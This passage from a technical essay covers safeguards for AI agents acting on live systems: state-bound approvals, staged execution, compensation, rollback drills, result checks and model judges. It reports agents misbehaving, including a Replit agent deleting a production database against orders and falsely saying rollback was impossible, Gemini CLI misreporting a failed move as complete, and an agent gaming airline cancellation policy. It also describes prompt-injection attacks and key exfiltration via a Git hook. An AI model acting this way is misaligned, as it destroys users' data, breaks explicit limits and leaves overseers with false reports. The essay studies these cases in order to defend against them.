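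*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

Both studies concern conversations with an agent, not reactions to an email, but they give a team reason to distrust a simulation in which all 400 customers welcome the news that the company has merged their accounts. The team may still find a complaint in the simulation that nobody had thought of.

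| Possible source of harm | Tool's preview | Run on a copy | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rules | Only if the preview evaluates them | Visible if the copy includes them | Often missed |
| Outside services | Usually absent | Only as test versions | A guess |
| Other users' activity | Absent | Only what the copy recorded | A guess |
| Real load | Absent | Only with artificial traffic | A guess |
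| Human reactions | Absent | Absent | A guess, probably too favorable |

### Three rehearsals of one deletion

The last step of the invented task shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose the storage provider deletes a volume's backups along with the volume. A preview of the deletion correctly lists one volume with its name and size, but omits the backups because it covers only the object named in the request.

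An engineer rehearses the deletion by creating a second volume in a test project, with the same settings and backup schedule. After the first backup runs, the engineer deletes the test volume and finds that its backup is gone too. The company can now store a backup elsewhere before it deletes the real volume.

Neither rehearsal reveals that a partner firm collects order data from the old volume at the end of every quarter. The partner's program runs on the partner's servers and uses an access key that the company issued years ago, so nothing in the test project fails when the copy disappears. A model might predict that an outside firm could still be using the volume, which would be a good reason to look but not evidence that such a firm exists.

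Even a more faithful copy of the company's system wouldn't contain the partner. The company can find the partner by checking who holds keys to the volume and reading an access log that covers at least one full quarter. Both records exist before the deletion, so this check belongs in a precondition.

### Tie the approval to the rehearsed plan

A rehearsal is useful only if the agent then carries out what it rehearsed, on a system that hasn't changed in any way that matters. *Loop Engineering* (2026) treats a human approval as a receipt r that the agent can use once. It is valid in the current state G only if

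valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

A person with the right authority must have approved this kind of action on this target, and the current version H(G) must be the one they approved. The receipt must also be unused and unexpired. If the agent revises its plan, it needs new approval. Approval to delete the test volume doesn't cover deleting the real one, because the target is different.

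The approval should also cover the effects that the rehearsal produced. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which records the objects an action may touch, the changes it may make and what must stay the same. In the record for one merge, accounts 201 and 202 might become one account with 14 orders, with no change to any other customer's data. EffectMatch ties the record to the current state of the task, the plan, the policy and an expiry time. In the paper's example, somebody approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, so the old approval no longer permits the payment.

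*Faramesh* (2026) instead describes a system that adds a human approval to its set of facts, then reruns the whole check before the action can start. The approval therefore can't override a rule that the action has since come to violate.

Designers have to choose which changes cancel an approval. If customers place 90 orders in two hours, the database changes about every 80 seconds, so an approval tied to the entire database would rarely last long enough to use. An approval for a merge should depend only on the two accounts, their orders, and the versions of the merge program and its rules. If each pair has its own approval record, a new order cancels only one of the 400 approvals, even if the manager approved them all at once.

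When something relevant has changed, the harness should stop, make a fresh copy and rehearse again. If the effects are the same as before, it could renew the approval for a low-risk action without asking the manager. If they differ, it should show the manager the difference, such as one extra order in the merged account, instead of the whole plan again.

### When a clean rehearsal is enough

The merges meet all the conditions for judging an action in advance. The harm depends on records and rules that the copy contains. The same merge program will later run on the live system, and its approval applies only to the state it was rehearsed on. Code can check the orders in each merged account, and the rehearsal affects nobody. The team still needs to confirm beforehand that the accounts in each merge belong to one person, because a father's and son's accounts can merge without a technical error.

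Running the refunds through a test version of the payment provider can confirm that the amounts are right and that the agent doesn't pay anyone twice, but it can't show what the customers' banks will do. Rehearsing the emails shows their final text and recipients, which is enough to catch a wrong name but not to predict complaints.

A rehearsal can give false assurance because its result is clean whether or not the part missing from the copy is harmless. The deletion rehearsal looks the same with or without the partner firm, and repeating it won't change that. The result sent to the approver should therefore list what the copy lacked, such as "no outside users, no live payments, no customer traffic", so the approver knows what still needs checking.

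## Run the action provisionally, then commit or roll back

In provisional execution, the agent works on a private copy while the harness holds its outgoing messages. If the finished work passes inspection, the copy becomes the live version, so the database contains exactly the merged accounts that somebody inspected. After a rehearsal, the agent has to discard the result and repeat the work on the live system, which may have changed in the meantime.

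Provisional execution works only for effects that the harness can keep private. Once a refund or an email has left the company, it can only be offset by another action, usually at some loss.

### From the first change to the release

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built around their definition of a commit, treats a whole task as one transaction. It works in five steps:

1. Before changing anything, it records what it would need to restore the prior state.
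2. It applies the agent's local changes to a private copy. The agent reads from this copy and so sees its own edits, but nobody else does.
3. It puts outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content, the earlier results that went into it and whether anyone has authorized it.
4. When the agent has finished, it checks the copy and the outbox together.
5. If the check passes, it copies the changes to the real system and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record of what happened.

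The condition for releasing a transaction T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here C_t is the set of constraints in force at time t, E is the set of outgoing effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it satisfies those constraints, no outgoing effect has been released early, and Cordon can still reverse every local change. So if the manager cancels the refunds at noon, any refund still in the outbox stays there.

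The fourth step catches harm that isn't visible in any single call, because Cordon tracks which results each later step used. In the outage example, Cordon links the chat message to the summary and the summary to the log with the API key, so it can hold the message even if the key no longer appears in the message in its original form. In the invented task, the same links would connect the merge of the father's and son's accounts to the customer email announcing it. If the merge fails inspection, the harness can drop the email too.

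A designer also has to decide how much work belongs in one transaction. If all 400 merges are in one transaction, one bad pair holds up the other 399. If each pair has its own transaction, the good merges can go ahead, but checking each pair won't reveal that the agent has merged 4,000 pairs instead of 400. The designer therefore needs small transactions for the merges and a separate check on the total number of merges.

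### What the harness can hold while the agent continues

Researchers who study crash recovery have long followed a similar rule, for which Hempel and colleagues cite a 2002 survey by Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson. A system that must remain recoverable holds its visible output until the state behind that output is safely committed. Suppose the company's server emails a customer that her accounts have been merged, then crashes and restarts from a state saved before the merge. The email is now wrong. If the server had saved the merge before sending the email, the email would still be correct after the crash.

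Following this rule is easy for some effects and impossible for others. KAIROS, the system that Hempel and colleagues built, distinguishes them by what the agent needs in order to carry on:

| Kind of effect | What the system does | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stageable: a change to files that the system controls | Applies it to a private copy | The copy, including the change | Editing a script |
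| Stallable: an outside request that only reports success | Holds the request | A stand-in reply | Sending an email |
| Blocking: a request whose answer the agent needs | Decides before sending it | The real answer or a refusal | Fetching a web page |

Whether a refund is stallable or blocking depends on how the company has set up the task. If the agent has to quote the payment provider's receipt number in each email, the refund is blocking, because the agent can't write the email until the refund has gone through. The refund becomes stallable if the mail system fills in the number when it sends the message. The agent then needs only a stand-in reply to continue, and the harness can hold the refund and the email together. Small changes like this are worth looking for, because a blocking request loses most of the benefit of provisional execution.

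Everything an agent does after receiving a stand-in reply may depend on an event that hasn't happened. KAIROS therefore holds later effects along with the first one, and decides on them all before releasing anything based on a stand-in. If it rejects the held effect, it can discard the files and requests, but it can't remove the stand-in from the agent's context. It has to tell the agent which effects it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands. Otherwise, the agent might tell the manager that it had paid a refund that was never sent.

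### What Cordon caught

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which ended in a policy violation when nothing intervened. They combined nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk, including writes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Adapted versions of the existing defenses stopped 14 violations, missed 26, and detected five only after the effect had committed. Cordon stopped all 45 before any effect committed.

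In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem ran a routine helper command that also added a line to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The request named only the helper, but Cordon ran it on the private copy, where the changed file was visible before anything became final. In another workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder the agent was permitted to use, so a sandbox would have let it run. Cordon counted more deletions on the copy than the policy permitted and discarded the deletions.

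The perfect score is weak evidence of how many violations Cordon would miss elsewhere, because its developers chose the risks to show what a check on a whole task can catch. They also adapted the rival defenses themselves. All 45 workflows contained a violation, so they can't be used to measure how often Cordon stops a task that has none. The developers used parts of two ordinary benchmarks for that. With Cordon, the share of tasks completed rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The developers treat the small rise as chance.

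The extra time came mostly from waiting for approvals. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every flagged action. It took 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because a rejected task ends early.

Cordon protects only what it can observe. It either blocks an unsupported tool or lets it run and records that it crossed Cordon's boundary, in which case Cordon can't roll back the tool's changes. To save time, the prototype also leaves some busy folders out of its snapshots, including the one where Git keeps its records and hooks, so Cordon could miss a command that installs a hook. A team that adopts such a system should check what it excludes before relying on the rollback.

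### Postponing the doubtful cases

KAIROS runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file operation and network request that crosses the machine's boundary, whether it comes from a declared tool or a script the agent wrote. KAIROS can release or refuse each one, or defer the decision.

KAIROS settles most cases with fixed rules. It blocks an effect if a rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source and the data it carries is allowed to go to its destination. It sends all other effects to a reviewer, which can be a person or a second language model. The reviewer decides before the effect becomes irreversible and can't release an effect that the rules have blocked. If the reviewing model fails or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS blocks the effect.

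Deferral solves the problem in the earlier Git hook example. KAIROS lets the agent install the hook in the private copy and carry on working. When the hook later runs and tries to send out the private key, the fixed rules block the request. The reviewer then has evidence of what the hook does and discards the hook. A harmless hook would have run without incident, and the reviewer could have released it.

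Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the reviewer. The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded and how many tasks the agent completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything it would have deferred | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% |

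The fixed rules provided nearly all the protection, and deferral kept the agent useful. In the runs without an attack, the rules released 83% of effects by themselves, and the reviewing model wrongly refused only one of the rest. But the strict setting switched off both the delay and the reviewer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from waiting for evidence. A reviewer that decided every doubtful case immediately might have achieved some of the same gain.

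These results come from a single run of each setting, and AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the tests didn't test the virtual machine itself. In a separate test that let an attacker rewrite the planted text over six rounds, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The remaining failures came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's, which a human reviewer could also do.

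KAIROS added about two milliseconds per file operation and made the models process 18% more text on ordinary tasks. Neither is a strong reason to avoid provisional execution.

### Offsetting what has already gone out

Some actions can't be held in an outbox until the task ends. An airline won't hold a seat while an agent compares hotels in three cities, so the agent has to make a real booking. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long tasks like this. A saga divides the task into smaller transactions that commit one by one, and pairs each with a compensating transaction.

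Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of agents. They write T_i for a step and C_i for its compensation. If step T_j fails, the system runs

C_{j−1}, C_{j−2}, …, C_1

The system undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the fourth booking fails, and the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip. For instance, it can keep the flight if a second hotel in Cologne has a room.

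To cancel a booking, the system needs the confirmation number, the terms and the deadline. Chang and Geng store these outside the conversation when the agent makes the booking, since a model may lose track of them in a long task. Similarly, a harness that doesn't save the provider's reference for each refund will have trouble finding the twelve that were wrong.

Chang and Geng describe compensation as returning a task to its original state, but their specification for canceling a flight includes "applicable fees". If a trip is canceled and the airline keeps $150, the hotel $40 and the railway $10, the customer's bookings are consistent again, but she has lost $200.

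The SagaLLM experiments offer little evidence about compensation itself, because nobody in them canceled a real booking or paid a fee. The experiments tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on four planning problems, and the paper describes the results case by case. In one problem, a family must sit down to Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., and a father's flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, cut an hour's drive to 30 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM stores the constraints and each person's last known position separately, and has other agents check the new plan against them. The example supports keeping such records outside the model.

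Undoing failed attempts can also help an agent succeed. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in cloud services, with separate agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing repairs. A safety rule called Transactional No-Regression forbids the system from leaving the service worse than it found it. If a repair makes matters worse, the undo agent reverses it and the repair agent tries something else. *STRATUS* reports a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud failures.

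The rule works well in this setting because engineers can measure whether a service has got worse and can often restore its configuration. It doesn't work for the 400 emails, because no error rate rises when an email misleads a customer, and an undo agent has nothing to reverse. Even in the cloud, a rollback can't restore the time users lost to error pages during a failed repair.

Compensating for a mistake requires finding everything that followed from it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that share a memory. Suppose one agent records that accounts 118 and 305 belong to the same man, and other agents use this to merge the accounts, write a customer profile and pay a refund. If that record is later retracted, MemTX follows stored links to whatever was derived from it. It marks the profile for rebuilding and logs each action as either compensated or "leaked",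 meaning it can't be undone. It also blocks irreversible calls while relevant records are still drafts.

In tests with five models, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that led to no downstream harm with any model, although Li and colleagues built the test cases for this purpose. The log only lists the compensating actions that are due, so somebody still has to carry them out. MemTX also classifies every tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, so it can't represent a refund that someone can cancel only in the first few moments.

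### What compensation leaves behind

If the agent wrongly refunds 12 customers, $600 in total, and nine of them agree to pay again, the company is still short $150. It has also lost the processing fees and the time its staff spent asking them.

Retracting a message is similarly incomplete. Suppose 300 customers read an email with a false statement, and 200 of them open the correction. The other 100 still believe the first email. Some of the 200 may already have called their bank or complained in public, and the correction doesn't undo that.

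Sagas also let other people see a mistake before it is compensated, because each step takes effect as soon as it commits. If the agent merges the father's and son's accounts at 10:00 and splits them at 10:30, the father can read his son's invoices in between. With staging, neither of them ever sees a merge that fails inspection. A team should stage whatever it can and use compensation only for effects it can't stage.

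### Put the steps that nobody can offset last

The order of steps determines how much a team will have to compensate for. Steps whose work the harness can discard should come first, then steps whose effects someone can offset, and last, steps whose effects can't be offset. After an irreversible effect, the task as a whole can't be rolled back, so the remaining steps should be ones that the harness can safely repeat until they succeed.

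The manager in the invented task listed the merges first, then the refunds, the emails and the deletion. That seems to follow the rule, but the agent might work through the list one customer at a time, and merge, refund and email the first customer before it starts on the second. If a fault in the merge program comes to light at customer 150, the company has already paid and written to 149 people. The agent should instead finish and check each stage before the next one begins:

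| Stage | What happens | Condition for release | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge all 400 pairs on a private copy | Each pair belongs to one person, and the merged account has the right orders | Discard the faulty merges |
| 2 | Copy the approved merges to the live database | Neither account has changed since the merge | Merge that pair again |
| 3 | Pay the refunds | The customer's merge is live, and the refund rule allows the payment | Stop, then ask for wrong payments back |
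| 4 | Send the emails | The provider has confirmed that customer's refund | Stop, then send a correction |
| 5 | Delete the old volume, as a separate task | The complaints are settled, and nothing reads from the volume | Restore it within 48 hours |

The deletion should come after the emails, although ordering the steps by grade alone would put it first, since it is R3 at first and the emails are R4. The emails will prompt some customers to report wrong merges, and the staff will need the old records to fix them. A step that destroys the means of repair should come after everything that might need repairing, whatever its grade.

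The agent sends the email after the refund, for the reason given in the 2002 survey. The email tells the customer that she has her money, so the payment should be final first.

### How rollback fails

A plan to restore the prior state from a backup fails if the backup doesn't work. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to postpone the premiere of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, to 2027 because somebody had deleted the finished edit and the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, but Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites a Swedish newspaper's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. TV4's investigation found that human error was the cause and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Early reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised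 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, had blamed an AI agent with access to the production server.

An agent that deleted the same folder would cause the same loss. Before the incident, anyone would probably have rated that deletion reversible, because a backup system was in place.

Retries can cause harm even when every backup works. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, describes a case where a payment provider accepts a charge but its reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent retries, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, she may not have paid at all. Refunds carry the same risk of being duplicated or missed.

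The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. A provider that receives the same label twice performs the action once and repeats its first answer. The harness should derive the label from the customer and the charge, for example "refund-118-May". If the agent makes up a new label for each attempt, the provider will treat each retry as a new refund. If a provider doesn't support labels, the harness has to look up the refund in the provider's records before retrying.

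Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, recommend building these labels into the tools, along with a log that the tool writes before each action, so that the agent doesn't have to manage them. Cordon uses such records to decide what to do after a crash:

| State of the task at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Ready to run, with no record of execution | Cancels the task |
| Partly executed | Leaves the decision to a person |
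| Under validation | Validates the task again |
| Approved, with the release under way | Finishes if the staged files still match its record, and otherwise rolls back |

Cordon doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This is a sensible default for refunds, since paying a customer late is easier to fix than paying her twice.

Effects can also leave through a channel that the harness doesn't control. KAIROS covers more channels than a system that sees only declared tools, but it can stage changes only to the agent's working folder. If the customer database runs at a hosting company, a merge is an outgoing request. KAIROS can hold that request, but the merged account won't exist until the request is sent, so the agent and the reviewer can't inspect it first. To let them do so, the subscription company itself would have to supply a private copy of the database.

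Finally, a task may depend on effects that the harness is holding. Hempel and colleagues measured this on open-ended tasks with planted instructions, in which the agent learns what to do along the way. KAIROS lowered the share of tasks completed from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. A designer can release effects at several points during a long task instead of once at the end, but less can be rolled back after each release.

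### Rehearse the restore

Published research offers limited help with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, found that researchers have concentrated more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability". A team therefore has to find out for itself whether its restore works.

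The rollback test by Chen and colleagues is a good model. They scripted five failures, and for each one they ran the bad step, undid it, counted the differences that remained and checked whether the work could continue. They compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git:

| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 runs |
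| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of them but didn't restore a file's original access permissions. A drill that compared only file contents would not have detected the permission change. Every method took a fraction of a second, so how completely a method undoes the changes matters much more here than how fast it runs.

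The subscription company could run a similar drill before it lets the agent touch the live accounts:

1. Build a test system without live credentials, and back it up in the same way as the real one.
2. Merge 20 pairs of accounts, one of them deliberately wrong, and place two new orders in the meantime.
3. Ask an employee who didn't write the instructions to undo the wrong merge, using only the access they would have in a real incident.
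4. Check that the wrong merge is gone, and that the other 19 merges, both orders and all access permissions are intact.
5. Cut the connection to the test payment provider during a refund, then let the agent resume, and check that it pays nobody twice and resends no email.
6. Delete the test database and restore it from the backup alone.
7. Record how long each restore took, and compare it with the time available before the undo window closes.

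The sixth step would expose a failed backup like TV4's while the original still exists. The company should repeat the drill whenever it changes the backup settings, the merge program or the agent's permissions, because any of these changes can break a restore that previously worked.

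## Inspect results and stop unsafe ones from spreading

The harness can discard a held email or a private copy before anyone outside sees it. But when the agent needs a call's answer straight away, as with a search of the support database, the call has to run on the real system before its result can be checked.

Post-hoc suppression keeps an unsafe result from spreading, which prevents harm that would arise only when somebody reads or uses the result. It doesn't undo what the call has already done.

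### A private record in a query and in an email

Suppose the agent in the invented task searches the support database, and one customer's note contains a card number. The query copies the note into the harness's memory. If the harness removes the number there, the model never receives it and can't repeat it, so nobody learns anything new and there is nothing to repair.

Now suppose the agent has already emailed the note to another customer. A check that spots the card number a second later can block the remaining emails, but that customer already has the number in their inbox, so the cardholder will probably need a new card whatever the harness does next.

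In a case between these two, the agent has read the number but not sent it. The number could turn up in any later call, so hiding the agent's next reply from the user isn't enough. The harness has to cut the agent's context back to before the query and delete any summaries or stored notes the agent has made since, while keeping its own record of the refunds.

A harness can suppress a result in several ways:

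| Measure | What it prevents | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | The agent or the user reading it | Anything the call changed, and any data in the request itself |
| Redact part of it | Anyone reading the parts that a detector recognizes | Secrets in a form the detector doesn't know |
| Quarantine a file | People and programs opening it | Copies that somebody made earlier |
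| Halt the run | The agent's next calls | Finished calls, and programs the agent has started elsewhere |

Withholding the output can fail to prevent harm even when a call only reads data, because a web request may already have sent the website a secret in the URL.

Quarantine suits files that other people or programs will pick up later. If the agent exports a list of merged accounts, the harness can put the file in a folder that only a reviewer can open. It has to do this before the nightly job sends such lists to the accounting firm.

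Redaction removes only the secrets that its detector finds. Sigdel and Baral's system redacts output directly after the tool runs and writes its log from the redacted version, so that the log doesn't leak the secrets too. Their detector searches for fixed patterns, such as the first line of a private key, and found 87.5% of the secrets they had planted in simulated output. At that rate, if 40 of the 400 customers had a card number in their notes, five numbers would reach the agent. The company could avoid most of this risk by having the query return only the fields that the email needs.

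### Compare the result with the tool's contract

A detector can recognize a card number in any output, but many errors show up only when the result is compared with the call that produced it. An account with 13 orders looks normal unless the harness has a record that it came from merging accounts with nine and five orders, which should total 14.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that gives every tool a contract, which consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and promise to return a confirmation number. Soteria uses the contracts at three points:

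1. Before the task starts, a model writes a plan, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the contracts and the company's policies. The proof assumes that each tool keeps its promise.
2. Before each call, a monitor checks the precondition and compares the call with the policies and the calls so far. If it blocks the call, the agent can look in the plan for another way forward.
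3. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition. If a cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't canceled, Soteria aborts the run.

Soteria aborts after even one wrong result because the proof no longer holds once a tool has broken its contract. It passes technical errors, such as network timeouts, to the agent, which may try again. Retrying a refund is safe only if each request carries a label that prevents double payment.

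The abort stops later steps from relying on a wrong result, but it doesn't reverse the call. If the refund tool's output shows that it paid $500 instead of $50, the harness can cancel the email announcing the refund, but the company still has to recover the money.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks and recorded no violations of their rules. Under the other safeguards, at most 93% of tasks in any test were free of violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the share of tasks completed within the rules was also much higher:

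| Benchmark | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gain isn't always this large. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. With Opus, the airline tasks cost about 80 cents each with Soteria and 32 cents without a safeguard.

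The absence of violations is limited evidence of safety, because the researchers counted violations using the same 98 rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. Most of the protection probably came from the checks before execution. The researchers didn't test the monitor with only the postcondition check switched off, so the results don't show how many bad outcomes that check caught.

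One of the rules does show what a check after execution can add. After an agent writes a file, it must read the file back to confirm its contents. A safeguard that judges one proposed call at a time can't enforce this, because the read comes after the write. Soteria checks the plan for this read and checks again at the end of the task. In one run without a safeguard, Gemini 3 Flash looked up some experiment results, wrote them to a file and stopped, without reading anything before or after the write.

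### Check the real state, not the agent's account of it

An agent can also look at the real system and still draw the wrong conclusion. Vanlightly's blog post *Remediation* discusses a 2025 case in which a user asked Google's agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then listed the contents of the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete.

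The old folder would have been empty whether the move had worked or not. A proper postcondition compares the new folder with what the old one held before the move:

files(new folder, after) = files(old folder, before)

The two sides should match in content as well as in names. To test this, the harness must record a list of the files and a fingerprint of each one's content before the first move. Likewise, once accounts 201 and 202 are merged, nobody can check that all 14 orders are there unless the harness has saved the two original lists.

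When the user asked Gemini to reverse the move, it tried to retrieve the files from the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly therefore doubts that an agent should repair its own mistakes, since it would attempt the repair with the same false belief that caused the damage.

An agent can also wrongly report that its damage can't be undone. In another 2025 case that Vanlightly describes, an agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, although he had told it not to touch anything. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and got his data back.

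The harness should check an agent's final report against the real state too. Suppose the subscription company's agent reports that it has paid all 400 refunds, although the payment provider rejected 12. The harness can find the error by downloading the provider's list of refunds and comparing it with the 400 that the manager ordered. The agent shouldn't make this comparison itself, because the result would again be its own account.

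### Three ways to judge a finished run

Many companies have a second model read the transcript of a run and decide whether the agent did its job. To find out how reliable this is, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applied several checks to the same 2,160 runs of airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. The agents used GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini.

The benchmark's own scoring mainly compares the final database with the correct one. The model judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls but doesn't know the correct answer. A third method, the commit-boundary check, uses no model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one:

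| | Agent changed data | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a change | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| Task called for no change | Fail: forbidden change | Pass |

In one run, an airline agent canceled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it to. The conversation ended politely. The judge passed the run, but the benchmark and the boundary check failed it.

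The judge's verdict matched the benchmark's on only 56.2% of runs, and the judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. When the judge assessed the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a team that tested it only for consistency would think it reliable.

To see which verdicts were right, two people labeled 120 of the runs without seeing any of the checks' results. They found 55 runs correct in every respect. In 53, the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and 11 of these involved a forbidden change. Im also had stronger models judge the same runs from full transcripts:

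| Check | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions it caught (of 53) | Correct runs it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Commit-boundary check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

A stronger judge caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct runs. Given the airline's or shop's policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but rejected nearly three quarters of the correct runs. If each rejection stopped an agent or called in an employee, that judge would be of little use.

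The boundary check's perfect score on forbidden changes is almost automatic, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark hadn't called for one, which is what the check tests. The check caught 24 of 53 wrong decisions, which is a fairer measure. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The check would also pass a $500 refund when $50 was due, because a refund was called for.

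Benchmark scoring has a different weakness. It can miss a rule that an agent broke on the way to the right final state. In a run that He and colleagues describe, an agent upgraded an airline reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then canceled it. The benchmark gave full credit because the task called for the cancellation. Im cites another study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden policy violations, even when the final state was correct.

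These numbers come from older agents in two kinds of customer service. Im and a colleague labeled the runs and often disagreed about whether a run had followed the policy. The sample deliberately covered different patterns of disagreement between the checks, so its raw counts aren't rates for all runs. The judges' bias towards passing runs is still clear, because it also appears in the full set of 2,160 runs.

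A company usually has no correct database to compare with, but for some tasks it can write down most of the correct answer beforehand, such as the manager's approved list of who should receive $50. The harness can compare that list with the payment provider's records line by line to find wrong recipients, wrong amounts and missing payments. A model judge is more useful for the emails, because comparing them with a list can't show whether a sentence is misleading.

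Any model that reviews results also needs all the relevant evidence. Im tested a model that reviewed changes before they ran, and it did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one case, it rejected a valid change to an order five times, repeatedly giving the reason that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was in the tool's result at character 950, but the harness had cut every message after 800 characters.

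### The cost of a late alert

A check after execution can be accurate and still come too late. If an agent causes harm at a steady rate r, the damage by the time it stops is

D = r × (T_detect + T_stop)

where T_detect is the time until somebody or something notices, and T_stop is the time it then takes to halt the agent. D can't exceed the total that the agent is able to damage.

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The story is based on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the details. The developer wanted the agent to test fixes on copies of the files without touching the originals, but the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the original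 files. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the pointers and deleted the files it found there.

The agent was destroying an average of about 468 files a second, so about 2,300 would have been lost before an alert at five seconds. If the developer had then taken 30 seconds to read the alert and stop the agent, the total would have passed 16,000. Nobody stopped the agent, and it told the developer plainly that it had broken something only after it had finished.

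The agent also damaged the project's Git records. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't restore the files because the agent had deleted their stored contents. A check that only listed the names would have suggested that the project was safe.

There are also ways to reduce D without faster detection. The agent was supposed to delete about 7,300 files, so a limit of 7,300 deletions would have saved at least 40,900 of the originals even if nobody had noticed anything. If the agent had been limited to 20 deletions a second, an automatic stop after five seconds would have capped the loss at 100 files, and the intended cleanup would have taken about six minutes. The harness could also have moved the files to a holding folder and emptied it a day later.

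The company can limit the refund rate based on the loss it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate ten wrong refunds and needs 60 seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, the agent can pay at most one refund every six seconds. At that rate, all 400 refunds take 40 minutes.

This works only for mistakes that the harness can detect within that minute. If a wrong merge is discovered only when a customer complains two days later, the agent will have finished long before. In that case, the company should merge 20 pairs and wait for complaints before continuing. A speed limit also doesn't help with deleting the old volume, because a single call does all the damage.

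### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

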